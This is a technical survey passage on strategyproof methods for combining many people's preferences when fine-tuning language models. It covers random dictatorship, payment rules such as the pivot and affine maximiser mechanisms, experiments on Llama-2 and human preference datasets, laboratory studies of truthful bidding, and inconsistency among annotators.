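Wojtowicz and colleagues set the estimation problem aside and ask which methods are strategyproof when people report their feature weights directly. Their system answers each question $z$ by choosing between two options. Write $\alpha_z$ for the features of the first option minus those of the second, and $p_z$ for the probability that the model chooses the first. The model's impact is the vector

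$$\psi = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z\,(p_z - \tfrac12)\big],$$

averaged over the questions that users will ask. A person with weights $\theta_n$ gains $\theta_n \cdot \psi$ compared with a system that tosses a coin for every question. A group's welfare is a weighted sum of its members' gains, so it is linear in $\psi$ too.

For example, suppose half the questions offer a choice between a brief and a long answer, and the other half between a warm and a neutral one, with the two answers always differing by one unit. A model that picks the brief answer 90 per cent of the time and the warm one 60 per cent of the time has an impact of (0.2, 0.05). Someone with a weight of 2 for brevity and −1 for warmth gains $0.4 - 0.05 = 0.35$.

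Welfare is a complicated function of a model's parameters, but describing models by their impact makes choosing one a simple geometric problem. The achievable impacts form a convex polytope that is symmetric around zero. In the example, it is a square with corners at ±0.25. Theorem 1 shows that each point inside the polytope corresponds to exactly one set of parameters, apart from changes that don't affect the model's answers to any question. Points on the boundary, where the model answers some questions with certainty, require parameters that grow without limit.

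One strategyproof method is to vote on each question separately. A person's reported weights determine their votes, and each question can be decided by majority or any other rule under which an extra vote for an option never makes it less likely. A false report can change only that person's votes, and each false vote either raises the chance of the option they like less or has no effect. This method avoids dictatorship because people's gains add up across questions, which rules out many of the preferences that Gibbard's theorem allows. Voting theorists have not described every strategyproof method, even for lotteries over a finite list of alternatives.

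A random dictatorship is a special case in which each option's probability equals its share of the vote. The provider can run it by drawing a person at random for each question and answering as that person would. By Theorem 3, a single set of parameters can give everyone the same expected welfare as this procedure. If two of three people prefer brief answers and one of the three prefers warm ones, parameters of 0.69 for brevity and −0.69 for warmth make the model choose the brief option two thirds of the time and the warm option one third of the time. When there are more kinds of question than features, the single model may answer particular questions with different probabilities than the random dictatorship would, but everyone's expected welfare is still the same.

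### How much a random dictatorship can lose

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible gain. It does badly when a large majority with a mild preference faces a small minority with a strong one. Suppose nine people prefer the first of two options by 1, and a tenth person prefers the second by 19. Always choosing the second option gives a total gain of 5 over a coin toss. The random dictatorship chooses it only 10 per cent of the time, which gives a total 4 lower than the coin toss.

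This does not conflict with the factor $k$, which is ten here, because that factor is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. It is also an upper bound for a dictatorship if no reward is negative and every person's favourite is worth 1, as in the version of Sun and colleagues' game that fixes the largest reward. The dictator then gets 1, and the total cannot exceed $k$. Wojtowicz and colleagues place no limit on the strength of preferences. If everyone in the example had to report rewards between 0 and 1, the random dictatorship would appear to achieve 8.2 out of a possible 9. The loss would disappear from the calculation only because rescaling discards the fact that one person cares 19 times as much.

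Measuring gains relative to a coin toss also matters. Suppose two people face the questions about brevity and warmth, one with weights of 1.1 and 0.4 and the other with −0.9 and −0.6. Their ideal models are exact opposites, so a fair random dictatorship is equivalent to tossing a coin, and the total gain is zero. A model that is always brief and never warm would give a total gain of 0.1, because the first person cares more about brevity than the second does, and less about warmth. The random dictatorship achieves none of this gain, even though neither person's preferences are much stronger than the other's.

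The loss is limited when people broadly agree. Proposition 6 bounds it by the average distance between individual weights and the population's mean weights, multiplied by the average length of $\alpha_z$. In the ten-person example, the bound on the average loss per person is 3.6, and the actual loss is 0.9.

### Why noise-free labels leave no room to exaggerate

As an earlier section explained, pooled training can affect welfare in the same way as following a randomly drawn labeler on each question. When it does, labelers do best by answering honestly, provided that labels contain no noise. Such training is a random dictatorship if each person labels the same share of every type of question. Otherwise, it is another form of voting by question.

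Honesty can be optimal here, even though Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that labelers can manipulate existing methods, because the settings differ in how much a label can express. In their example with two labelers and responses $a$ and $b$, labeler 1 truly prefers $b$ by ¼, while labeler 2 prefers $a$ by ½. Labeler 1 lies by exaggerating its margin to ¾, still in favor of $b$. With noisy labels, the provider can detect the margin because labeler 1 now chooses $b$ in 68 per cent of comparisons instead of 56. Without noise, labeler 1 would choose $b$ every time in either case, so the exaggeration would not change any label on this pair.

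Noise-free labels therefore record the direction of a preference but not its intensity. Once labels are noisy, Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a labeler always gains by scaling up all their weights further, so no report is optimal. The distance from a random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as honest labelers become more decisive, and the possible gain from exaggerating shrinks with it. The equivalence to a random dictatorship also assumes that training fits the labels without a penalty. Even a simple penalty on large parameters shifts the model's impact, and the argument does not cover fine-tuning with a KL penalty.

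### Limiting a group's influence instead

A language model usually has many possible responses to choose from, not two. In that case, pooled comparisons do not contain enough information to carry out a random dictatorship. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* demonstrates this with two populations and three responses:

| | Rankings, best to worst | Random dictatorship's probabilities for $x$, $y$, $z$ |
|---|---|---|
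| Population 1 | a third each: $x\,y\,z$; $y\,x\,z$; $z\,x\,y$ | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Population 2 | two thirds: $x\,y\,z$; one third: $z\,y\,x$ | 2/3, 0, 1/3 |

In both populations, two thirds of people prefer $x$ to $y$, two thirds prefer $x$ to $z$, and two thirds prefer $y$ to $z$. A provider that sees only these percentages cannot tell the populations apart.

The proposed method, population-proportional alignment, instead uses upper bounds on each response's first-place support. For each response, it calculates $u$, the share of people who prefer that response to the rival it does worst against. Anyone who ranks a response first prefers it to every rival, so its first-place support cannot exceed $u$. The model then produces responses in proportion to their values of $u$. Here these are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the model produces $x$ half the time and each of the other two a quarter of the time.

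Groups can still gain by lying. If the people in population 1 who favour $y$ claim to prefer $z$ to $x$, the share who appear to prefer $x$ to $z$ drops to a third, the three values of $u$ become equal, and the probability of $y$ rises from a quarter to a third.

Theorem 4.11 caps the result. If a group makes up a share $w$ of the population, no lie can raise the probability of its favourite response above

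$$\frac{u}{u + 1 - w} \;\le\; \frac{1 + w}{2},$$

where $u$ is the honest value for that response. Since a group does best to name its true favourite, as noted earlier, it can gain only by misreporting how the rivals compare with one another. That can lower the rivals' values of $u$, but not below their true first-place support, which adds up to $1 - w$. In the example the cap is exactly a third, so the liars end up with no more than their share of the population.

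The simpler cap, $(1+w)/2$, is weak for small groups, since it would allow the favourite response of a tenth of the population to reach 55 per cent. But a small group's favourite can come close to that level only if most other people also prefer it to each alternative, and such a response is a reasonable compromise.

This limit on influence is a weaker requirement than strategyproofness, so the method can achieve much more welfare. In the example of ten labelers with a shared second choice, the method produces that choice 47 per cent of the time when everyone is honest, and total welfare is about 53 per cent of the optimum, compared with 10 per cent under any dictatorship. The guarantee covers only the probability of each group's favourite, so a group that cares about its second choice may still have reasons to lie.

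### Rewarding accurate labelers with influence

When training takes place in repeated rounds, a provider can offer future influence in place of money. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, design a mechanism of this kind. In each of $T$ rounds, $N$ labelers report the probability that one response is better than another. The provider combines their reports in a weighted average, trains the model, and later observes which response customers prefer. It then updates each labeler's weight:

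$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\,\big(1 - \alpha \cdot \text{average squared error of labeler } i \text{ in round } t\big).$$

The error is the difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which is 1 if customers prefer the first response and 0 if they prefer the second. The provider sets the step size $\alpha$ according to the number of labelers and rounds. With five labelers and 100 rounds, it is about 0.12.

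A labeler who believes that customers will prefer the first response with probability 0.7 has an expected squared error of 0.21 if they report 0.7, and 0.30 if they exaggerate to 1. Reporting their true belief minimises the labeler's expected error in each round, so it also maximises their expected weight in every later round.

The mechanism also gives more weight to labelers who prove accurate. Hao and Duan prove that, over $T$ rounds with $N$ labelers, the total squared error of the weighted average exceeds that of the best single labeler in hindsight by at most $3\sqrt{T \ln N / 2}$. With five labelers, the average excess per round is at most 0.27 after 100 rounds and 0.027 after 10,000. With an unweighted average, the excess per round may never shrink, since one labeler could be right every time while the others are consistently wrong.

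The median also fails when labelers want the largest possible total weight over all rounds, as Hao and Duan assume. Each labeler then wants their own report to be the median, so they may all settle on the same number, whether or not it reflects anyone's preferences. The median works well in the setting of Kleine Buening and colleagues, where labelers care about what the model does.

The proof of truthfulness depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose a labeler with a fifth of the weight wants the combined probability to be 0.7, and the others all report 0.4. Reporting 0.7 honestly gives a combined probability of 0.46, while reporting 1 gives 0.52. A labeler who cares about the current model may give up future influence for that gain, and in the final round the labeler has no future influence to lose.

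Conflicting groups pose a deeper problem, because the mechanism treats preferences as predictions of a single truth and assumes that labelers believe customers share their preferences. Suppose 80 per cent of customers always prefer one response and 20 per cent the other. A majority labeler who reports 0.8 has an expected squared error of 0.16, while a minority labeler who reports 0.2 has one of 0.52. After 100 rounds with a step size of 0.12, the majority labeler has about 90 times as much weight. A minority labeler who understood the customers would also report 0.8, so the provider would learn nothing about what the minority wants.

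## Tests on trained models and recorded human preferences

The proofs show that groups can gain by lying and that some rules remove this gain. They do not show how large the gain is with real reward models, or how much welfare a strategyproof rule loses on people's actual preferences. Kleine Buening and colleagues support the pessimistic median in their main text with proofs but no experiments, so most of the empirical evidence comes from three other teams.

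### Two lies on Llama-2

Sun and colleagues built two games on Llama-2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. In one, the model is a general assistant, and one group wants harmless answers while the other wants funny ones. In the other, it summarises Reddit posts, and one group wants summaries that are faithful to the post while the other wants good overall quality. Each game has three versions, with groups of 3 and 7 members, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3, for a total of six cases.

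Group 1 tries two lies in each case. It either multiplies its reported size by a factor $\alpha$, or pushes its reported reward away from the other group's by reporting

$$\tilde r_1 = \beta\, r_1 + (1-\beta)\, r_2$$

with $\beta$ above 1. At $\beta = 1.5$, an answer that scores 0.6 for harmlessness and 0.8 for humour gets a reported reward of only 0.5. This looks like a lie about rewards, but in the combined score it acts as a lie about weights:

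$$w_1 \tilde r_1 + w_2 r_2 = \beta w_1\, r_1 + \big[w_2 - (\beta - 1)\,w_1\big]\, r_2.$$

With five members each and $\beta = 1.5$, the provider in effect trains with weights of 7.5 and 2.5. With sizes of 7 and 3, the weights become 10.5 and −0.5, so the provider would train the model to be slightly less funny. The total weight stays at 10, so this lie does not weaken the KL penalty the way an inflated size does. It requires group 1 to know the other group's reward model, and it can produce negative rewards, which the standard form forbids.

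Both lies raised group 1's valuation. But when the provider collected the affine maximiser payment, each lie raised the charge by more than it raised the valuation, so group 1's utility was highest when it reported honestly in all six cases.

### Choosing among blended models

Testing every lie by fine-tuning would take a new training run for each report. Sun and colleagues instead trained one model on each of two rewards and averaged the models' parameters in different proportions, a technique called Rewarded Soups. For each set of reports, the provider picked the blend with the highest objective value. Sun and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such blends perform about as well as models trained on several rewards at once.

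This shortcut nearly guaranteed the result about payments. The truthfulness proof holds for any fixed set of models, as long as the provider finds the best one and calculates the charges from the same numbers. Comparing every blend on a short list always finds the best one. If a group had gained by lying, that would have indicated a programming error rather than a flaw in the theorem. The gain from lying without payments is more informative, because it depends on how much harmlessness and humour conflict in the trained models.

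No model in these tests was trained on a combined reward, with or without a false report. The tests therefore don't cover problems that arise when training falls short of the optimum, such as group 1 profiting from claiming a third member in the early-stopped run. They also don't cover the two shortcuts for calculating charges or random differences between training runs.

The tests also omit subtler lies, such as understating the reward for the compromise, which was group 1's best lie about rewards in the running example. The blends differ only in how they balance two rewards. If group 1 exaggerates its size enough, the provider picks the blend that group 1 likes best, so no other report could gain more. Searching for better lies would be worthwhile only with a richer set of models.

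### Three groups and random games

Sun and colleagues also simulated three groups, using other researchers' published scores for models tuned for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Group 1 cares about helpfulness in the first four rows below. In the last row, groups 1 and 2 each care about a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness. Each cell gives the value under an honest report and then under the lie.

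| Group sizes | Group 1's lie | Total gain | Utility after the charge | True objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | Size × 1.5 | 2.66 → 3.00 | 0.57 → 0.50 | 3.08 → 3.00 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Size × 1.5 | 1.05 → 1.05 | 0.43 → 0.43 | 6.94 → 6.94 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Size × 2 | 1.05 → 3.54 | 0.43 → −1.83 | 6.94 → 4.68 |
| 3, 1, 4 | $\beta = 2$ | 0.79 → 2.66 | 0.79 → −1.04 | 5.37 → 3.54 |
| 2, 3, 1 | Size × 1.5 | 1.03 → 1.51 | 0.61 → 0.39 | 3.01 → 2.79 |

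Without payments, these lies give group 1 between one and about 3.4 times its honest total. When a group of four claims to have eight members, the other two groups' combined gain falls from 5.89 to 1.14. With payments, as the theory requires, group 1 loses as much as the true objective does, apart from rounding.

These figures are rough guides to the size of the problem. The totals omit the KL penalty, so the simulations test the ordinary pivot payment, not the version adapted to fine-tuning. Because the same few models recur throughout the results, overstating a group's size by half can change nothing, while doubling it changes almost everything. The scores are rescaled so that, for each quality, the best available model gets 1 and the worst gets 0. A gain of one unit per member could therefore correspond to a large or a small difference in the answers users see.

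A further simulation involves no language model. It has five groups with between one and ten members each, and ten possible responses with random rewards. Group 1 takes an amount $\varepsilon$ from its reported reward for its least-liked response and adds it to its favourite. Averaged over 100,000 random games, the results are:

| $\varepsilon$ | Change in valuation | Change in utility after the charge |
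|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.0011 | −0.00001 |
| 0.002 | +0.0021 | −0.00004 |
| 0.01 | +0.0087 | −0.0008 |
| 0.05 | +0.0180 | −0.0053 |
| 0.1 | +0.0182 | −0.0056 |

For small lies, doubling $\varepsilon$ doubles the gain in valuation but quadruples the loss in utility. This agrees with the earlier finding that the payment rule penalizes small lies very lightly. At $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the loss is about a hundredth of what the lie would have gained without payments. The effects level off above $\varepsilon = 0.05$, probably because the least-liked of ten random responses is typically worth about 0.02 and a reported value cannot go below zero.

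### Advertisers and sampled answers

Soumalias and colleagues tested MOSAIC, the mechanism that reweights sampled answers, on 50 user questions, each with two invented advertisers. They ran each question with 25 random seeds, for 1,250 runs. The initial model was the chat version of Llama-2 7B, and each advertiser's model was the same model with an added instruction to promote that advertiser's product. They computed each advertiser's reward by comparing its model with the initial model, as described earlier, and set the penalty strength to 1.

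The experiments compare candidate answers generated by the initial model alone with those generated after adding short descriptions of the advertisers to its prompt. In one example, a user asks how to learn an instrument online, and the advertisers sell music lessons and instruments. With ten candidates and the descriptions, the returned answer recommends both companies by name. Without the descriptions, it mentions neither company and gives general advice about practising and finding a teacher.

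Soumalias and colleagues measured convergence by calculating how probable the returned answers would be under the optimally fine-tuned model. Four candidates generated with the descriptions did better on this measure than twenty generated without them, and twenty with the descriptions almost reached the benchmark.

Soumalias and colleagues used the probability that the initial model gives to its own answers as a stand-in benchmark, because training the optimal model for every question would have been impractical. If the optimal model's answers are more or less varied than the initial model's, this benchmark is too high or too low. A mechanism that always returned the most likely answer could also score above the benchmark, even though it would approximate the optimal distribution poorly. The result is good evidence that the descriptions speed up convergence, but weaker evidence that twenty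 candidates are enough.

With the descriptions, the advertisers' rewards and the auctioneer's revenue both rose as the number of candidates increased, and advertisers still gained on average after paying. Without them, extra candidates left the advertisers' rewards unchanged or slightly lower. The payment adjustment, which gives an advertiser with no stake a utility of zero, raised the correlation between an advertiser's reward and its utility from 0.4 to 0.8, so the advertisers that gained most were more often those that valued the answers.

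Soumalias and colleagues estimate that convergence takes about as much computation as five ordinary queries. They found similar results with Google's flan-t5-large, and twenty candidates were also enough with more than two advertisers.

These runs measure how well the mechanism works when advertisers report honestly, while the argument that they will do so comes from the proof. The advertisers' conflict is also mild, because one answer can recommend both companies. One answer cannot as easily satisfy both an emergency department that wants short answers and a clinic that wants long ones, so the welfare results may be too optimistic for such groups.

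Llama-2 dates from 2023 and flan-t5 from 2022, and the size of the gains may not carry over to newer models. The interference that Lu and Jiang measured also varied greatly from model to model. The amount a group can gain without payments depends on the model, although the truthfulness proofs do not.

### What a random dictatorship costs

For rules without payments, the practical question is how much welfare they lose when everyone is honest. In August 2026, Wojtowicz and colleagues measured this for the random dictatorship, the strategyproof rule that answers each question as a randomly drawn person would. They used four sets of recorded human choices:

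- **Kidney allocation.** Respondents chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on five features such as years of waiting and years of life gained. Each made about 400 choices.
- **Food distribution.** Nineteen people involved with the charity 412 Food Rescue each made 45 choices between organisations that could receive donated food.
- **Trolley problems.** Participants in the Moral Machine, an online survey, chose which of two groups of characters to save. The analysis covers people who gave between 100 and 500 answers.
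- **Language model responses.** 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset, which covers five countries, chose between responses. A separate model converted each response into 15 features.

Wojtowicz and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight that person puts on each feature. A person's welfare is how much better a model's decisions are than a coin toss, measured by that person's weights. The benchmark is the model with the highest total welfare. A loss of 26 per cent means that the random dictatorship achieves 74 per cent of the benchmark's improvement over a coin toss.

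| Choices about | Welfare lost | Average majority margin | Largest possible loss if everyone cared equally | Held-out choices predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 34% | 87.8% |
| Language model responses | 26.0% | 0.60 | 40% | 74.5% |
| Food distribution | 31.0% | 0.52 | 48% | 79.5% |
| Trolley problems | 41.8% | 0.41 | 59% | 60.1% |

The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people on the two sides of a question, so a margin of 0.60 means an 80-20 split. The loss grows as the margin shrinks because a randomly drawn person is more likely to disagree with the majority.

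### Why the worst case did not appear

In theory, a small minority with intense preferences can make the random dictatorship lose all of the best model's gain, or even more. To see how far the four datasets are from that case, suppose everyone cares equally about every question. On a question with a margin of $m$, the best model always picks the majority's option. The random dictatorship picks it with probability $(1+m)/2$, so it achieves a fraction $m$ of the best model's gain. Over many questions, the fraction is at least the average margin, because questions with larger majorities contribute more of the gain. The loss is therefore at most 1 minus the average margin, shown in the fourth column of the table.

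All four losses are well below that limit. In the earlier example of nine people with a mild preference and a tenth who cared 19 times as much, the margin was 0.8, so the limit would have been 20 per cent. But the actual loss was 180 per cent, because the rule did worse than a coin toss.

Wojtowicz and colleagues use the weights to explain why the worst case does not occur. In the kidney and food datasets, people mostly agree on whether a feature counts for or against an option and differ over how much it matters. In the other two datasets, they often disagree about the direction as well. Agreement on direction does not explain the order of the losses, since the food dataset has more of it than the language model dataset but a larger loss. People who all value both need and short delivery distances can still disagree when a choice trades one against the other. The majority margin captures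 such disagreements and correctly orders the four datasets by loss.

The estimation method may also hide a minority with intense preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues infer how strongly people feel from how consistently they choose, so someone who cares a great deal but answers carelessly appears to care little. Their main analysis and their test of how well the weights predict choices both penalise large weights, which makes extreme preferences look more moderate. Most of these participants also judged cases in which they had no personal stake. The students who need to hear about the Pell Grant in the earlier college-admissions example have the kind of stake that could produce the worst case.

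The trolley figure is the least reliable of the four. For a sample of 200 participants, the estimated weights predicted only 60 per cent of the choices left out of the fit, and the predicted probabilities were less accurate overall than a constant guess of 50:50. Errors in individual weights can make people look more divided than they are. The kidney figure is much more reliable. Adding squared features raised prediction accuracy from 87.8 to 89.1 per cent, and leaving them out lost only 1.1 per cent of the welfare. This loss was at most 4 per cent across all four datasets.

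### Who was harmed

Averages do not show that some of the 2,387 annotators were worse off under the best model, ordinary pooled training and the random dictatorship than under a coin toss. Their preferences run against the model's decisions on the questions that matter most to them. When people choose consistently, the random dictatorship spreads welfare most evenly of the three in all four datasets.

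Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested a rule that maximises total welfare while keeping everyone's welfare above a chosen floor. It removed the harm below that floor, but average welfare fell as the floor rose. Most of this loss came from protecting a small number of people, which constrained the model for everyone else. The rule is not a safe replacement for a strategyproof one because it gives extra weight to anyone who seems badly served, and labeler 1 manipulated max-min training by exploiting such weighting.

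All the annotators in these tests are honest, and the random dictatorship still loses 26 per cent of the best model's gain on language model responses. The tests don't measure how much of that gain would be lost if the provider used the best model and annotators exaggerated. If exaggeration would remove more than 26 per cent, the random dictatorship is the better choice for this group. If it would remove less, the provider does better to accept some lying.

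## Whether people report truthfully when honesty is optimal

The truthfulness proofs assume that a group knows what it wants and can see that reporting honestly is in its interest. Economists have run laboratory experiments to test whether people see this under the pivot payment, the rule used to decide where to put the street lamp. The experimenter tells each participant how much a public project is worth to them and pays them according to the outcome. The experimenter can then tell who lied by comparing the reports with the assigned values.

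### The pivot payment in the laboratory

Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, explained the pivot mechanism to groups of five or ten people who did not know one another's values. Hardly anyone bid truthfully. This misreporting cost much more than the experimenters had expected, and they did not determine its cause. Saijo and Yamato (2007), in *セキュア遂行* (a Japanese article on "secure implementation"), quote the experimenters' conclusion: "we do not believe that the pivot mechanism warrants further practical consideration".

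Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suspected that participants could not see why honesty was best, so they varied how much participants learned about the payoffs. Some participants played with several different assigned values, and their bids moved closer to the truth. Others received a detailed table of what they would earn, and many more of them bid exactly truthfully.

Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006), in *Secure Implementation Experiments*, went further and showed participants only the payoff table, not the rule behind it. Students in Tokyo and at Purdue University played in pairs for eight or ten rounds, with a new partner each round. Each pair decided on a project that would cost one partner 6 and bring the other 8, so it was worth carrying out. In a second version, the partners chose a level on a scale instead of a yes or a no. Their ideal levels were 12 and 17, and a related charge made honesty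 optimal.

Homma, Wakayama and colleagues (2017) also used only payoff tables, over 20 rounds, in *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*. Their paper gives the figures for the two oldest experiments below.

| Experiment | What participants saw | Truthful or equivalent choices |
|---|---|---|
| Attiyeh and colleagues | Rule | Under 10% of bids |
| Mori and Kawagoe | Rule | 16% of bids |
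| Mori and Kawagoe | Rule and payoff table | 47% of bids |
| Cason and colleagues, yes or no | Payoff table | Both partners in 50% of pairs |
| Homma and colleagues, yes or no | Payoff table | Both partners in 61% of pairs |
| Cason and colleagues, scale | Payoff table | Both partners in 81% of pairs |

The last three rows are based on a stricter standard, because both partners had to choose well. Individually, the two types of participant in the experiment by Homma and colleagues chose an optimal report 74 and 82 per cent of the time. Hiding the other partner's payoffs made no significant difference, as one would expect if participants understood that honesty is best whatever the other partner does.

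Partial honesty can still be useful. Homma and colleagues compared the pivot payment with a simpler rule, under which both partners offer money and the project goes ahead if the offers cover its cost. Under the simpler rule, the project went ahead in 316 of 400 cases when partners could see each other's payoffs, but in only 103 when they could not, significantly less often than under the pivot payment. Groups that share a model can't see each other's payoffs either, since each knows only its own preferences.

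*The pivotal mechanism revisited* (2025) examined whether subgroups with a common interest would collude. It reports little collusion, even though participants knew one another's preferences and had a simple collusive strategy available. However, the participants could not talk to one another, and departments of one hospital can, so this result is weak evidence that departments would not collude.

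### Lies that cost nothing

Mori and Kawagoe blame misreporting on the pivot payment, because in any particular situation some lie does just as well as the truth. If the opponent of a project honestly reports a loss of 6, a supporter who gains 8 gets the same result by claiming 8, 10 or 20. The supporter therefore cannot learn from experience which claim is best.

The results of Cason and colleagues fit this explanation. In 90 of the 180 pairs in the yes-or-no version, at least one partner departed from the optimal reports. But in 60 of those 90, the apparent dishonesty was harmless, because the project still went ahead and neither partner could have earned more by changing their own report.

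Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, worry instead that two people who learn by trial and error could get stuck making false reports. Suppose the opponent claims a loss of 12 and the supporter claims a gain of 0, so the project fails although it should go ahead. The supporter could rescue it only by claiming at least 12 and paying a charge of 12 for something worth 8. The opponent is content with the outcome, so neither has a reason to change. Of the 625 possible combinations of reports in the experiment, 165 were traps of this kind, yet only one of the 180 pairs ended up in one. In another 29 pairs somebody made a costly mistake, and the project failed every time.

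Saijo and colleagues call a mechanism secure if honesty is a dominant strategy and every stable combination of reports produces the same outcome as honesty. They prove that no mechanism for a yes-or-no project can both be secure and always choose the option with the highest total value. A secure mechanism can always choose the highest-value option for some goods that vary continuously, such as the level on the scale.

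Fine-tuning with a KL penalty and the affine maximiser payment belongs with the scale. As noted earlier, a group loses more from a lie the further the lie moves the model. It loses nothing only if the lie leaves the model unchanged, which means that the group's reported weighted rewards differ from its true ones by the same constant for every response. If no group can gain by changing its report, every group's report must meet this condition. Their combined score is then also off by a constant, so the model and the charges are the same as if everyone had been honest.

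The 81 per cent in the table is therefore a better guide to fine-tuning than the 50 per cent, but it is probably too optimistic. The students picked one of 25 numbers from a table that listed every possible result. A hospital department has to score an enormous range of responses, and it would learn slowly from experience because the payment rule penalises small lies so lightly.

### Could the charge be obvious?

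The economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard in 2017, called obvious strategyproofness. A mechanism meets it if every participant has an obviously dominant strategy. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a participant might first depart from it, the worst result of sticking to it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

An auction with a rising price is obviously strategyproof. While the price is below what the item is worth to a bidder, quitting earns zero, and staying can never earn less because the bidder can still quit later. A sealed auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid is not obviously strategyproof, because an honest bid might lose and earn nothing while an inflated bid might win at a low price. To see that honesty is best, the bidder has to compare the two bids against each possible set of rival bids. Li found in experiments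 that people made fewer mistakes under obviously strategyproof rules.

The affine maximiser payment resembles the sealed auction. The table gives the utility of the emergency department (group 1) in the running example, with a one-member clinic whose tastes the department does not know:

| Department's report | Clinic has opposite tastes | Clinic shares the department's tastes |
|---|---|---|
| The truth: 1, 0.6, 0.2 | 1.20 | 1.58 |
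| A lie: 1, 0, 0 | 1.10 | 1.51 |

Honesty is better in each column. But the department can earn 1.51 by lying and may earn only 1.20 by telling the truth, so honesty is not obviously dominant. The department also has to take the charge on trust, because the charge depends on a model that the provider trains without the department and never releases. A provider that keeps the money has a reason to overstate the charge.

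A price list would make the choice easier. The provider could show the department several models with their prices:

- The clinic's own model is free and worth 0.992 to the department.
- The model that honest reports produce costs 0.208 and is worth 1.408.
- A model tilted further towards danger signs costs 0.474 and is worth 1.572.

The department's net gain is largest with the model that costs 0.208, and it can see this without thinking about the clinic. However, the provider can draw up the list only once it has everyone else's reports, so only the last group to choose could receive it. The others could receive sample lists based on guesses about the remaining groups, like the payoff tables that helped in the laboratory. Each guess would require training another model without the group receiving the list.

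### Annotators who contradict themselves

Laboratory participants know their values because the experimenter assigns them, but groups that share a model have to work out their own, usually by asking members to judge responses. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask whether such judgements reflect stable preferences. They studied two datasets with 100-point scales: PRISM, in which people rated chatbots' answers, and PluriHarms, in which they rated how harmful it would be to answer a prompt. They used software that compares the meaning of texts to find similar items rated by the same person, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

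By this measure, 36 per cent of the PluriHarms pairs were inconsistent. For PRISM the share was between 20 and 55 per cent, depending on which pairs counted. But similar items can deserve different ratings, and some of the PluriHarms pairs differed in ways that should have affected the ratings. Among pairs that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 29 per cent of the ratings differed by more than 15 points, and 17 per cent by more than 30. These figures come from only three pairs of prompts. In one pair, an annotator rated the harm of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other.

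The clearest cases are 44 in PRISM where a person gave scores at least 15 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. One annotator rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute 25 of these cases to people having no real preference. In another 14, they think people formed a view on the spot. For example, someone scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, possibly because it could seem either balanced or evasive.

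To see how much inconsistency matters, they used a different measure, which compared how much a person's harm ratings varied within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they varied across random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

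This does not establish that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who rates a mild question about privacy differently from a serious breach will have more varied ratings within that theme than someone who rates everything about privacy alike. The filter may therefore remove discerning annotators along with careless ones. In a simulation with five annotators per prompt, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 verdicts, but using only the less consistent half also changed 11. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. They also found no demographic or psychological trait that would let a developer screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

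The payment rule gives groups little reason to solve this problem themselves. If the emergency department's report is off by up to 0.15 (equivalent to 15 points) for each response, the error lowers its utility of 1.200 by at most 0.045. The effort of repeating every question to get steadier answers could easily outweigh that loss. Averaging many members' answers reduces random errors, but not errors in the same direction, such as those caused by a question's wording.

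A group could also exploit unstable answers without anyone lying. If one wording of a question makes its members' ratings more extreme, the group can use that wording and report the results faithfully. DSIC means that a group does at least as well by reporting its true ratings as by lying, so it doesn't apply when a group has two sincere sets of ratings and no fact settles which is true.

### Whose preferences a group reports

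Sun and colleagues assume that all members of a group have the same reward model. Suppose the emergency department consists of a doctor with rewards of 1, 0.6 and 0.2 for the three responses and a nurse with rewards of 0.2, 1 and 0.2. Their average rewards are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2. The standard form requires the largest reward to be 1, so the department has to report 0.75, 1 and 0.25, and its influence on training is a quarter greater than the sum of its members' preferences would justify. The more a group's members disagree, the more the rescaling exaggerates their preferences. The provider could avoid this by collecting a reward model from every member and adding them up, but it would then have to decide whether to charge the members separately.

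The proof also assumes that the person reporting both benefits from the model and bears the charge. If the doctor runs a department whose members all share the doctor's tastes, and the hospital pays the bill, the doctor has the same incentive to exaggerate as if there were no payments. Exaggerating gives the doctor a better model, and the hospital pays the higher charge. The hospital could take the charge out of the department's budget, but the doctor would still bear only part of it.

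If the department asks all its members and pools their comparisons into one reward model, members can gain by mislabelling, as the 40 per cent minority did in the Borda example. The provider's payment rule doesn't stop them, because it depends only on the department's report.

### Outside the laboratory

Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, recalls the economist Leif Johansen's 1977 objection that governments almost never decide on public goods by asking people to reveal their preferences. Officials draft a plan, hold hearings and revise it. Saijo adds that a complete description of someone's preferences could require infinitely many numbers, which nobody can communicate without effort. Reward models ease this difficulty because a network trained on a limited number of comparisons can score any response, though the scores are only as reliable as people's answers to those comparisons.

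Developers have collected preferences from the public without charging for influence. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. Sun and colleagues and Soumalias and colleagues tested charges in simulations, so nobody spent their own money.

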